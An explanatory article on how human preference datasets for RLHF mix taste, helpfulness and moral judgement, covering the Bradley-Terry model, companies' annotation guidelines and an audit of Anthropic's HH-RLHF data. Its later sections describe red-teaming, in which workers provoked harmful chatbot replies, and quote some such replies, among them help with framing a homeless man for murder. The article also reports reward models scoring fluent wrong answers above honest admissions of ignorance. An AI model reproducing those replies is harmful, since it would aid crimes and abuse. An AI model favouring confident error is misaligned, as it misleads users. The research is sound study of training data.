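# How human preference datasets for language models mix taste, helpfulness and moral judgement

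## What a preference comparison records

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human choices. An annotator, who may be a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user, reads a prompt and two or more responses and picks the best one. Developers gather many thousands of these choices into a preference dataset, which contains the prompts, the responses and a label for each chosen response. They then adjust the language model that writes the responses until it produces more of the kind people chose. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the dominant way of using people's preferences to fit language models to human goals and values, and describes a newer variant, in which another language model does the comparing, as a major trend.

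A preference comparison records which response an annotator chose, but not why. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to find out whether their fifteen-year-old is vaping. Response A is a numbered list that covers which smells and small devices to look for, how to search a school bag unnoticed, and how to read the messages on the child's phone. Response B is one long paragraph that recommends an honest conversation but doesn't say what to look for. Ruth picks A because she dislikes long blocks of text. Imran doesn't care about the layout and picks A because it answers the question. Marta finds A rather cold, but picks it because she believes that a parent has a duty to find out, and that it would be wrong to tell this one just to trust the child. Someone else might pick B because they think it is wrong to read a teenager's messages in secret. The dataset records Ruth's, Imran's and Marta's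 choices identically, as a preference for A over B.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, say that annotators differ in how they weigh qualities such as factual accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone. They complain that the makers of preference datasets routinely reduce several people's answers to one label.

### From the click to the trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) traces today's standard pipeline to OpenAI's InstructGPT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced that model, is still a good guide to the steps.

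1. Developers collect prompts. OpenAI took most of its prompts from customers who were trying out earlier models, and had its annotators write the rest.
2. A language model that has already learned from human-written examples generates several responses to each prompt. Generation involves chance, so the same prompt yields different texts.
3. An annotator compares the responses. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons, a ranking of nine thirty-six. Where several people judge the same responses, developers may also merge their verdicts, for instance by majority vote.
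4. Developers train a reward model on the comparisons. This is usually a second language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single score.
5. The original model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model limits how far training can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

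No annotators take part in step 5. Developers can collect new comparisons, as OpenAI did, but between rounds the single score replaces all the reasons annotators had for their choices.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from clicks to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

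Here *r* is the score of a response and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A's chance rises to 73% if its score is 1 point higher than B's, 88% if it is 2 points higher, and 95% if it is 3 points higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for a pair is −log 0.73, about 0.31, if the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

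The formula can predict which response people will choose without accounting for why they choose it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested how well the gaps between their reward models' scores predicted crowdworkers' choices. Models trained only on comparisons about helpfulness predicted the odds very accurately, while models trained on both helpfulness and harm were slightly under-confident.

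Each probability depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities. *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that scores are comparable only between items or features that the training comparisons connect. If annotators compared poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, and the two shared no features, the data would not determine whether a good poem should score higher than a good recipe.

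Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model. Under the penalised objective in step 5, the ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Liu and colleagues show how to solve this for the reward, which equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That last term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, so developers can substitute the scaled log-ratio for *r* and fit the language model directly to the clicks. This method uses the same formula and clicks as before, so the reasons behind the clicks remain ambiguous.

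### Taste, helpfulness and moral judgement

Ruth, Imran and Marta had three different grounds for the same choice, and each ground needs a name.

Taste is liking or disliking a response's manner, such as its tone, length or layout, without claiming that others ought to agree. Ruth's dislike of unbroken paragraphs is clearly taste, since she wouldn't think anyone mistaken for enjoying them. Preferences about length are often harder to classify. A reader may simply like short answers, or she may want one because she has to act on it in the next five minutes.

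That would make it a matter of helpfulness, which is how well a response serves the purpose of the person who asked. If somebody asks for 200 degrees Celsius in Fahrenheit, 392 is a more helpful answer than 350, however it is phrased. Helpfulness is harder to judge when the purpose is uncertain. The parent asked how to find out about the vaping, but presumably wants a healthy child. An annotator who thinks secret searches would backfire might choose B as the more useful answer, and to an observer that choice would look like a moral objection to snooping.

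A moral judgement is a verdict that giving a response is right or wrong, and the person who makes it means it to hold whether or not they like the response. It is easiest to recognise when the liking and the verdict differ, as when an annotator laughs at a well-turned joke about a disabled colleague but still thinks the chatbot should not have told it. Swearing is a less clear case, because someone who rejects an answer for its bad language may find it distasteful or may think it wrongs the person addressed, and might struggle to say which. Safety datasets group many such verdicts under the label "harmlessness", together with judgements about offence, illegality and refusal (declining to do what the user asked). Philosophers dispute whether a moral verdict can be separated from liking at all, and taste, helpfulness and moral judgement serve here only as working categories for sorting the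 reasons people give.

### Why the labels do not reveal the mixture

Now put invented numbers on the vaping example. Say that A beats B by one point on taste and one point on helpfulness, and loses by one point on moral acceptability. (Marta would dispute the last figure.) Let the score be a weighted sum of the three:

$$r(A) - r(B) = w_T(+1) + w_H(+1) + w_M(-1)$$

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) credits Springall with treating Bradley-Terry scores as a linear combination of features in 1973. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting such a model amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. In a real reward model, the features are thousands of internal numbers (4,096 for Mistral 7B, a small open model), and they have no labels such as "taste".

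Different weights on taste, helpfulness and morality, listed here in that order, can produce the same 73% chance of choosing A. Weights of (1, 1, 1) give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Weights of (2, 0, 1), for someone indifferent to usefulness, give 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. Weights of (0, 2, 1), for someone indifferent to style, give 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. Weights of (1, 0, 0), for someone who cares about layout and has no moral concerns, also give 1. The probability therefore cannot determine the weights, because it provides only one equation for three unknowns.

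Other pairs can help only if they vary in the right attributes. Suppose the dataset also includes pairs that differ only in moral acceptability. If annotators choose the less acceptable response 27% of the time, the moral weight must be 1, which rules out (1, 0, 0). But if taste and helpfulness always rise and fall together by equal amounts, the choices determine only the sum of their weights, which is 2, and any split fits equally well. More labels of the same kind would not help, because by the standard formula that Liu and colleagues give for the information in a comparison, a pair with equal differences in taste and helpfulness provides no information about how to divide the weight between them.

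This becomes a problem when the trained model writes responses in which the two qualities don't go together. Training pushes the model towards whatever scores well, including polished but useless answers, and the three sets of weights score those answers differently.

| How A differs from B | Weights (1, 1, 1) | Weights (2, 0, 1) | Weights (0, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better style, more useful, less acceptable | 73% | 73% | 73% |
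| Better style only | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| More useful only | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| Better style, less useful | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Less acceptable only | 27% | 27% | 27% |

*Chance of choosing A under each set of weights (invented figures).*

The middle rows describe pairs that would separate the weights, either because the responses differ in only one quality or because one response is better on one quality and worse on another. For example, an experimenter could reformat response B as a numbered list without changing its advice, then ask people to choose between the two versions. Around fifty independent votes would usually be enough to distinguish 73% from 50%.

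Even then, the percentages are averages across annotators and can hide disagreement between them. If half the annotators give taste, helpfulness and moral judgement weights of (2, 0, 1) and the other half (0, 2, 1), the first group chooses a more stylish but less useful response 88% of the time and the second group 12%. The average is 50%, the same as if every annotator had weights of (1, 1, 1). On pairs that differ only in style, the divided annotators choose the more stylish response 69% of the time and the uniform ones 73%, but a gap this small takes far more votes to detect. A dataset that records who made each choice can reveal the disagreement, provided that each person judges enough pairs.

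### What ordinary sampling leaves out

Datasets seldom contain such pairs by chance, because the candidate responses are too alike. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the output of 21 language models. Participants varied widely in whether they preferred responses that expressed traditional or secular values, and responses that stressed security or self-expression. The models, answering in English, leaned almost uniformly toward secular and self-expressive responses. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the ordinary way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. A grieving user who wants a religious answer can't show that preference by choosing among four secular ones.

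The researchers then asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" in one go, and the figure rose to 60%. This is a large improvement for little effort, and it reveals value preferences that were previously hidden. But it doesn't control for other differences between the responses. A religious response to grief may also be warmer or longer than a secular one, and someone may choose it for its warmth.

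Another remedy is to ask annotators for more than a choice between responses. They can judge helpfulness and harm separately, as they did for a dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), or explain their choices in writing. Coyne argues that vague instructions lead annotators to apply different standards, and recommends breaking annotation into separable dimensions.

All of this assumes that annotators notice what they would care about. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula with

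$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the gap that the annotator would see after careful thought, β is the attention that the comparison receives, and η is a default pull, for example towards whichever response comes first. Suppose a response contains bad medical advice that would cost it four points with anyone who spotted it. If attention is a quarter of what it should be, the flaw costs one point, and the data look the same as if annotators had noticed the problem and thought it minor. A small moral weight can therefore mean that people don't mind, or that they didn't see. A steady pull towards familiar formats does its damage differently: it fits the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, and the reward model absorbs it as though it were quality. Xing proves that choices alone cannot in general disentangle reward, attention and defaults, however many of them one collects.

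When Bai and colleagues at Anthropic tested their reward models on a question about American presidential elections, the models scored a fluent explanation with subtle errors much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers had written both responses by hand, and the models had been trained only on machine-written text, so the example shows that reward models can make this error but not how often they do.

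Xing also looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), a public website where people compare chatbots. If a single score for each chatbot explained every vote, then for any three chatbots A, B and C, the log odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A would add up to zero. The sums differed from zero by more than sampling noise would explain. This is good evidence against a single scale of quality but weaker evidence of uneven attention, because voters who care about different things can produce the same pattern.

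### The datasets that recur

Researchers studying preference data often use the same few datasets, which differ in nearly everything that matters for separating taste, helpfulness and moral judgement. In UltraFeedback, a language model, GPT-4, judged the responses. DICES contains safety ratings rather than choices between responses.

| Dataset | Who judged | What they had to decide | What the dataset contains |
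|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Bai and colleagues | US crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and workers on the freelance site Upwork | Which response is more helpful and honest; in a separate task, which is more harmful | Binary choices without their strength: about 118,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harm |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, from Ji and colleagues | A team of over 28 annotators, working jointly with AI | Which response is more helpful and which less harmful, separately; also one overall choice | 166,800 preference records, plus labels for 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity |
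| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | How good each response is on several criteria, helpfulness and honesty among them | Scores with written critiques |
| HelpSteer2, as Xu and colleagues describe it | Five human annotators | How good each response is, on numerical scales | Mean scores at first; individual ratings in a later release |
| LMArena | Visitors to a public website | Which of two models gave the better response | Votes on pairs of models |
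| PRISM, as Zhang and colleagues describe it | A demographically balanced group of annotators | Which response they prefer, among answers from several of 21 models | Preferences from conversations that often concern values |
| Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues | Annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Which response they prefer, among candidates generated to differ in values | 233,319 comparisons; written explanations accompany 44% of annotations |
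| DICES, as Xu and colleagues describe it | A deliberately wide range of hired annotators | Whether a chatbot's output is safe | Safety ratings that researchers can compare across demographic groups |

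## What annotators are asked to judge

An annotator's choice depends partly on the question. In the vaping example, Marta picks response A when asked which answer is better, but she would pick B if asked which is warmer. If she were asked whether A broke a company rule against helping people read private messages, she would have to say yes, whatever she thought of the rule.

OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the website LMArena each asked a different question of the people who judged responses. None asked outright whether giving the response would be right or wrong. The three companies described their instructions in 2022 papers, and their current practice may differ.

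### OpenAI's two sets of priorities

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT and gave them written definitions of "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". A helpful response followed the user's intention, answered the question they meant to ask, and didn't ramble. A truthful response contained accurate information and corrected false premises, such as the assumption that Hillary Clinton had been to jail. A harmless response avoided physical, psychological or social harm to people, and damage to property, the environment or important institutions.

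These headings don't match the division between taste, helpfulness and moral judgement. OpenAI counted rambling against helpfulness, but rambling may only annoy the reader, which is a matter of taste. Under "harmless", OpenAI asked for kindness and respect towards other people, which is a moral demand. It also listed bad real-world advice there, although such advice is usually unhelpful too.

The definitions come from guidelines for the final evaluations, in which annotators judged the finished models. OpenAI told annotators then that truth and harmlessness usually mattered more than helpfulness, but while collecting the training data it had told them to put helpfulness first. Anyone who reads the evaluation guidelines as a description of what InstructGPT learned will therefore get the priorities backwards. The finished models' behavior fit the training priorities. The researchers reported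 that in most cases the models did what the user asked, even if it could lead to harm.

As an exception, the evaluation guidelines let annotators favour a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or lending. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that annotators ask themselves which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. They could answer that question for any kind of reason, such as Ruth's dislike of long paragraphs.

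Early in the project, annotators had to say whether a response was "potentially harmful", but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how customers would use the text. Abusive language from a chatbot is harmful, for instance, but a developer might want samples of it to train a filter. The researchers switched to narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the response denigrated a protected class or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Annotators also had a box for "expresses moral judgment", which recorded whether the response moralised, not whether they thought it morally acceptable.

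OpenAI also chose its annotators partly for agreeing with its researchers. Applicants flagged sensitive content in a set of texts and ranked several responses to the same prompts. The researchers compared the results with their own labels, looking for roughly 75% agreement on each test. They also marked applicants' own answers to sensitive prompts out of seven, looking for an average of about six, and asked which topics or cultural groups applicants felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. Once hired, annotators could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

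It isn't clear that the screening made much difference. The researchers also hired a second group from the same agencies without testing them. These annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the screened ones did, and they agreed with one another slightly more (77% of the time, compared with 73%). But people from the same agencies may be alike in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison what a very different group would have chosen.

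The wording of the instructions may have had a more visible effect. InstructGPT tended to hedge. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model had learned this preference. They didn't test the explanation, which would have required a second set of labels collected without that instruction.

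### Anthropic's free hand and its worked examples

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to test training methods and did not want to define "helpful" and "harmless" themselves. For the most part, they let crowdworkers "interpret these concepts as they see fit". For the helpfulness labels, workers asked a chatbot for help. For the harm labels, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful response.

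*Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, gives the label as "more helpful or harmless, depending on the task at hand", which reverses the second question from the more harmful response to the more harmless one. The two versions may not be equivalent. If both responses are polite refusals, a worker who must name the more harmful one has little basis for choosing, and might pick the ruder or the less useful.

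Anthropic's workers wrote their own side of the conversation, so they judged how well the model helped with their own requests. OpenAI's annotators mostly had to guess what an unknown customer wanted, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the annotators could guess wrong. In this respect, Anthropic's workers came closer to judging actual helpfulness, although a paid worker who invents a request may have no real use for the answer.

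The workers' freedom also had limits. Workers on the helpfulness task could open expanded instructions with examples. In one, a user wants to know the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic called an invented fare of $317 a terrible response and told workers never to reward such behaviour. In another, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, and the chatbot asks for a more detailed description of the pets. Anthropic considered this friendly but too indirect.

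On the same page, workers read that the chatbot should always be polite and friendly, should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour, and should politely refuse to help with anything "highly inappropriate". These standards have little to do with usefulness, and a worker who followed them would sometimes choose a refusal as the more "helpful" response on moral grounds. The red-teaming task also involved manners, because Anthropic asked workers to get the chatbot to say obnoxious and offensive things as well as harmful ones. So although Anthropic separated the two tasks, each label could still mix taste with moral judgement.

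Anthropic looked at the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the early data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. It didn't select for agreement with its researchers, guessing that good writers would also be good judges. When its researchers later labelled about 320 comparisons, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. That would have fallen short of OpenAI's 75%, though the two companies used different material.

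### Sparrow's rules and LMArena's open question

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind broke good behaviour into 23 short rules. Their chatbot, Sparrow, answered factual questions with the help of web searches. One rule was "Do not make statements which are threatening", and others prohibited financial advice and claims to have feelings or religious beliefs. An annotator received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then reported whether it did. In a separate task, annotators read several possible replies and picked the best.

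Someone who applies a rule may not be making a moral judgement. An annotator who checks whether a reply offers financial advice is mostly judging its content, and can answer yes while thinking the rule overcautious. DeepMind made the judgement that a chatbot should not give financial advice. Its researchers wrote the rules after reading studies of harmful language and consulting experts, including an in-house lawyer. Other rules leave more to annotators. To apply the ban on stereotypes and "other harmful generalising statements", they have to decide which generalisations do harm.

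In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared labels for factual features with labels for rule violations and concluded that training a model to judge people "requires a modified approach to labeling data". On this view, developers can't assume that a list of what a response contains can replace people's verdicts on whether it breaks a rule.

LMArena doesn't define what makes a response "better", so voters can choose the one they find more enjoyable, more useful or more decent. The votes are a fair record of what the site's visitors like overall, but they measure any single quality less well than answers to a narrower question would.

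### Whether guidelines change the answers

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two legitimate purposes for asking people to label text. In descriptive annotation, researchers encourage annotators to give their own opinions, as in a survey, so that they can study how opinions vary. In prescriptive annotation, the dataset's makers write down a single view and ask annotators to apply it instead of their own. A social media company enforcing its content policy would want prescriptive annotation.

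A dataset's purpose determines what disagreement between annotators means. In a prescriptive project, it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear, and the makers should fix the problem. In a descriptive project, it may be what the researchers wanted to find, although they can't always distinguish a real difference of opinion from a careless mistake. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets for language technology commit to neither purpose, so their labels don't clearly show the range of opinion or follow a consistent policy.

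To illustrate the difference, they had 60 people, randomly split into three groups of 20, label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a short definition of hate speech.

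| Group | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 74% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The first group's kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, not far below the 74% observed.

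The control group had the official-sounding question, yet its members agreed with one another no more than people who reported their feelings did, and the disagreements within each group were about much the same posts. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. If so, a company that asks for "harmless" responses and adds a one-sentence definition will mostly collect personal opinions.

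Glaese and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect with chatbot conversations. They collected 1,078 conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, and had two annotators check each one against the specific rules about harm and a general rule against statements "that could be considered harmful". On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any of the specific rules and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule.

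Specific rules have gaps, however. When people tried to break the general rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific rule covered, all involving misinformation or hazardous information. Higher agreement also doesn't mean that annotators have made a better moral judgement, since they can apply a bad rule consistently.

In both experiments, people judged single texts rather than choosing between two responses. Neither experiment compared the questions "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should the chatbot give?" Coyne cites a large body of survey research in which tiny changes in wording altered people's answers, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect annotators. Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving the same pairs to random groups, changing only the question, and counting how often the chosen response changes.

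### Coyne's three roles for annotators

Even a perfectly clear question doesn't explain why a company should act on annotators' answers. Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators could play, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

Under the extension model, annotators judge responses on behalf of the designers, who don't have time to judge them all. Marta's job would be to guess whether the company would want its chatbot to explain how to read a child's messages. If she guesses wrong, the company has no reason to keep her judgment.

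Under the evidence model, her answer gives the company a reason to change its mind. She may know something about the matter itself, for example whether secret searches tend to damage families. Or her answer may be evidence of what her community thinks, either because she understands its views or because she is part of a representative sample.

The authority model gives an annotator's answer weight because of who she is. Coyne imagines annotators as a "mini-legislature", a representative group whose decisions the company agrees to follow even when it thinks them mistaken. One objection is that the company hires the annotators and writes their questions, so they can't have independent authority over it. Coyne replies that governments create agencies that operate independently and even supervise the governments that created them. The comparison depends on the company's commitment, because the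 company can end the annotation project, whereas a government agency usually has legal backing.

Each role calls for a different way of running the project.

| Role | Whom to recruit | Example question from Coyne | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels | One verdict is usually enough |
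| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | See whether annotators agree with one another | One verdict is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Use neither of these checks, since real opinions differ | Keep the percentages |
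| Authority | A random, representative group | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Use neither of these checks | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority vote |

The question in the last row comes closest to asking for a moral judgement about giving a response, though an annotator might also answer yes for legal or commercial reasons.

Coyne thinks some of these roles can't be combined. If a company recruits people because they agree with it, they lack the independence their authority would depend on. Evidence and authority go together more easily. A jury's verdict, for example, counts both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are ordinary citizens chosen at random. Extension and evidence normally conflict, unless designers simply want annotators to track some outside standard, in which case an annotator who tracks it well serves both purposes.

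Coyne advises choosing the annotators' role separately for each quality. He would leave the chatbot's tone mainly to the designers, because there is no correct tone and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. He wants evidence about facts for medication doses, evidence about community standards for offensive words, and a representative group with the authority to decide political controversies. The role is hardest to choose for moral questions. Annotators can supply evidence if some moral answers are right whatever anyone thinks, but somebody has to decide if nothing settles a dispute between reasonable people. Coyne accepts that the choice of role therefore depends on the nature of morality.

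### Testing his classification

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. The screening strongly supports this, as does the researchers' statement that "we are aligning to our preferences". But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were also aligning the model to the annotators' preferences, and implicitly to what OpenAI's customers valued, since the customers supplied the prompts. They also asked annotators to work out what each user wanted. The project fits Coyne's exception best, because the designers largely wanted annotators to follow someone else's preferences.

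He also calls the project self-defeating, meaning that parts of it work against each other. His evidence is that OpenAI tested applicants on flagging sensitive speech and asked how well they could recognise it for different groups, as though it wanted independent evidence about offence. The test is weak support for his charge, because OpenAI's researchers had labelled the material themselves and scored applicants on agreement with those labels, as recommended under the extension model. The question about groups is stronger support, because a company that only wanted copies of its own judgement would have little reason to recruit people with knowledge of many groups.

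Coyne labels Anthropic's project as evidence because Bai and colleagues selected workers for the quality of their conversations and put their hopes in the "wisdom of the crowd". He notes that the researchers slightly undermined this approach by discussing hard cases with workers on Slack, which made the workers' judgement less independent. The expanded instructions are a more serious problem, because a worker who marks down the invented air fare after reading them is applying Anthropic's standard. Anthropic provided those instructions only for the helpfulness task, so the evidence label suits the red-teaming data better.

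Coyne's second charge is that vague instructions cause fragmentation, in which some annotators follow the company's standards, others their community's and others their own. He illustrates it with OpenAI's request that annotators ensure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless". In the guidelines, a page of definitions and tie-breaking rules followed that request, so annotators had more help than the quotation suggests. All 19 who answered OpenAI's satisfaction survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. But the definitions leave open whose idea of harm should prevail when the company and the public differ. Coyne suspects that annotators might not be able to put this difficulty into words, in which case a satisfaction survey would miss it. A better check would be to ask annotators, right after a choice, whose standard they had applied.

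Coyne's third charge is misattribution, which happens when a company misdescribes its annotators' role. He is especially concerned about companies that present annotators as independent experts or representatives while keeping control, because the blame for harm can then appear to be shared. OpenAI's researchers did the opposite by naming themselves as a source of the preferences. Anthropic's phrase "as they see fit" is harder to reconcile with its worked examples, but Bai and colleagues qualified the phrase and printed the examples in the same paper, so the charge is mild.

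Coyne's "evidence" label doesn't fit Sparrow very well. Annotators supplied evidence about whether a reply broke a rule, but DeepMind had already decided the rules. Coyne recognises this division of labour in Anthropic's constitutional AI, a method in which designers write principles and a language model applies them in place of annotators, and he treats it as a mixture of extension and something else. Sparrow's rules are specific enough to carry DeepMind's preferences in the same way, and the main difference is that people applied them.

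Coyne thinks that asking people only which response they prefer suits the authority model, because they aren't being asked for evidence of anything. LMArena asks this kind of question, but its voters are whoever visits the site, and Coyne would give authority only to a random or representative group. A developer who trains on their votes therefore can't claim a public mandate for the result, especially on moral questions, which the voters may not have had in mind.

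## Inside Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset

Anthropic published its comparisons as HH-RLHF, so outsiders can check the choices its workers made. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* that developers have trained more than 200 models on the dataset. They also read thousands of its conversations and found that most of the responses recorded as harmless were either useless or harmful.

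### Two tasks that ran in opposite directions

In both tasks, a crowdworker chatted with a language model and saw two possible replies at each turn. The worker picked one, which became part of the conversation, and then wrote the next message. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred the reply they picked, and Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences.

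Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply, so conversations tended to improve as they went on, while workers on the red-teaming task picked the more harmful reply, and conversations got worse. The training data reverse the red-teaming choices, so the reply the worker rejected becomes the "chosen" one. For example, a worker might ask how to break into a neighbour's car and get one reply with clear instructions and another that trails off into gibberish. The worker would pick the instructions as more harmful and continue from there, and the gibberish would enter the dataset as the harmless choice.

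Anthropic set the task up this way so that workers could push the models as far as possible. In early versions, some workers had to pick the less harmful reply while trying to provoke harm, which confused them and led to mistakes. But Bai and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the reversed method. After the first turn, workers were often comparing replies from a chatbot that had already begun to give harmful ones, so the data contained few good answers to bad requests. A model could learn from this data what to avoid, but not what to do instead. The researchers wanted it to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They advised other developers to have workers pick the better reply.

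About 95% of the harm comparisons also came from Anthropic's first model, which had not yet been trained on the workers' choices. Anthropic collected about 42,000 harm comparisons with this model, 2,000 with a system that typically wrote 16 replies and used a reward model to pick the best, and none with models already trained by RLHF. The helpfulness comparisons were more evenly spread, with about 44,000 from the first model, 52,000 from the system that picked the best reply, and 22,000 from the RLHF models.

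### What the "harmless" responses contain

Chehbouni and colleagues read 400 conversations to develop categories, then labelled a random sample of about 4,200 from the 42,000 whose final reply counted as the harmless choice. They judged whether that reply was acceptable in itself rather than whether it was better than the alternative.

| Label | What it covers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
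| Acceptable | The chatbot refuses for safety reasons, or explains what is wrong with the request | 11.8% | A user calls old people a burden on society, and the chatbot says this sounds unfair and offers to talk about it |
| Unhelpful | The reply is harmless only because the model failed to perform | 44.5% | A user wants a list of perverse words, and the chatbot prints a placeholder where a word should be |
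| Harmful | The chatbot answers a harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion about a minority group | 43.7% | A user wants to pay an illegal immigrant off the books, and the chatbot offers to help and says where to buy a slave |

Workers chose the more harmful of two replies and had no way to mark both as unacceptable. The dataset treats the other reply as the harmless choice, even if it is also harmful. In one conversation, a user posing as a detective wants to frame somebody for murder and suggests a homeless man who is in jail for being drunk. One reply proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The other asks whether the detective has any homeless friends he could choose instead. The second reply is the harmless choice in the dataset because the worker named the first as more harmful.

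The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two replies' scores, so it treats a pair scoring −4 and −5 exactly like a pair scoring 5 and 4. No particular score marks the point at which a reply becomes acceptable. A moral judgement needs such a point, so the scores can't show whether either reply is morally acceptable.

A reward model can still learn a useful ranking from pairs of bad replies if it also sees better ones. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harm, and the models picked the intended response 86% of the time. The models also gave lower scores to chatbot replies that another project's annotators had labelled harmful. Bad replies that annotators preferred to worse ones do more damage when a developer trains a model to imitate them.

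The audit's percentages are somewhat uncertain. Its authors did the labelling themselves, with one reader per conversation. When they labelled 400 conversations a second time, the totals for each category barely changed, but agreement on individual conversations was only moderate (a kappa of 0.50). In one disputed reply, the chatbot said it wished the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational. One reader considered this harmful and another acceptable, a disagreement as much about politics as about how carefully they read the reply. Some workers also asked innocent questions, and none of the three labels clearly fits a sensible answer to one. Still, the acceptable share would have to be several times larger for "harmless" to be a fair description of the typical winning reply.

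BeaverTails, a later dataset, has the same problem. Its annotators first labelled each response safe or unsafe and then ranked pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues report that the annotators had labelled 45% of the preferred responses unsafe. Unlike Anthropic's dataset, BeaverTails kept these labels, so a developer can find those responses and leave them out.

### What workers counted as harmful

Chehbouni and colleagues used a clustering program to sort the red-teaming prompts into ten groups: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and a group they called irrelevant. Workers asked how to make other people feel pain, how to get a dog high, and where the actor Ryan Reynolds lives. The irrelevant group includes questions about whether time flows only forwards and what the chatbot would write if it were eating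 alphabet soup.

The dataset doesn't record how serious each harm is, so a comparison about alphabet soup has the same weight in training as one about rape. The audit attributes this range to Anthropic's decision to leave "harmful" undefined. That is probably right in general, but some of the odd questions may have a simpler explanation. Bai and colleagues reproduce a Slack message in which Anthropic gave its regular workers suggestions for the red-teaming task. These included testing the chatbot's honesty with nonsense, such as by asking why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, and treating factual mistakes as harmful. A worker who followed this advice would have used the harm label for plain inaccuracy, which elsewhere in the project counted against helpfulness.

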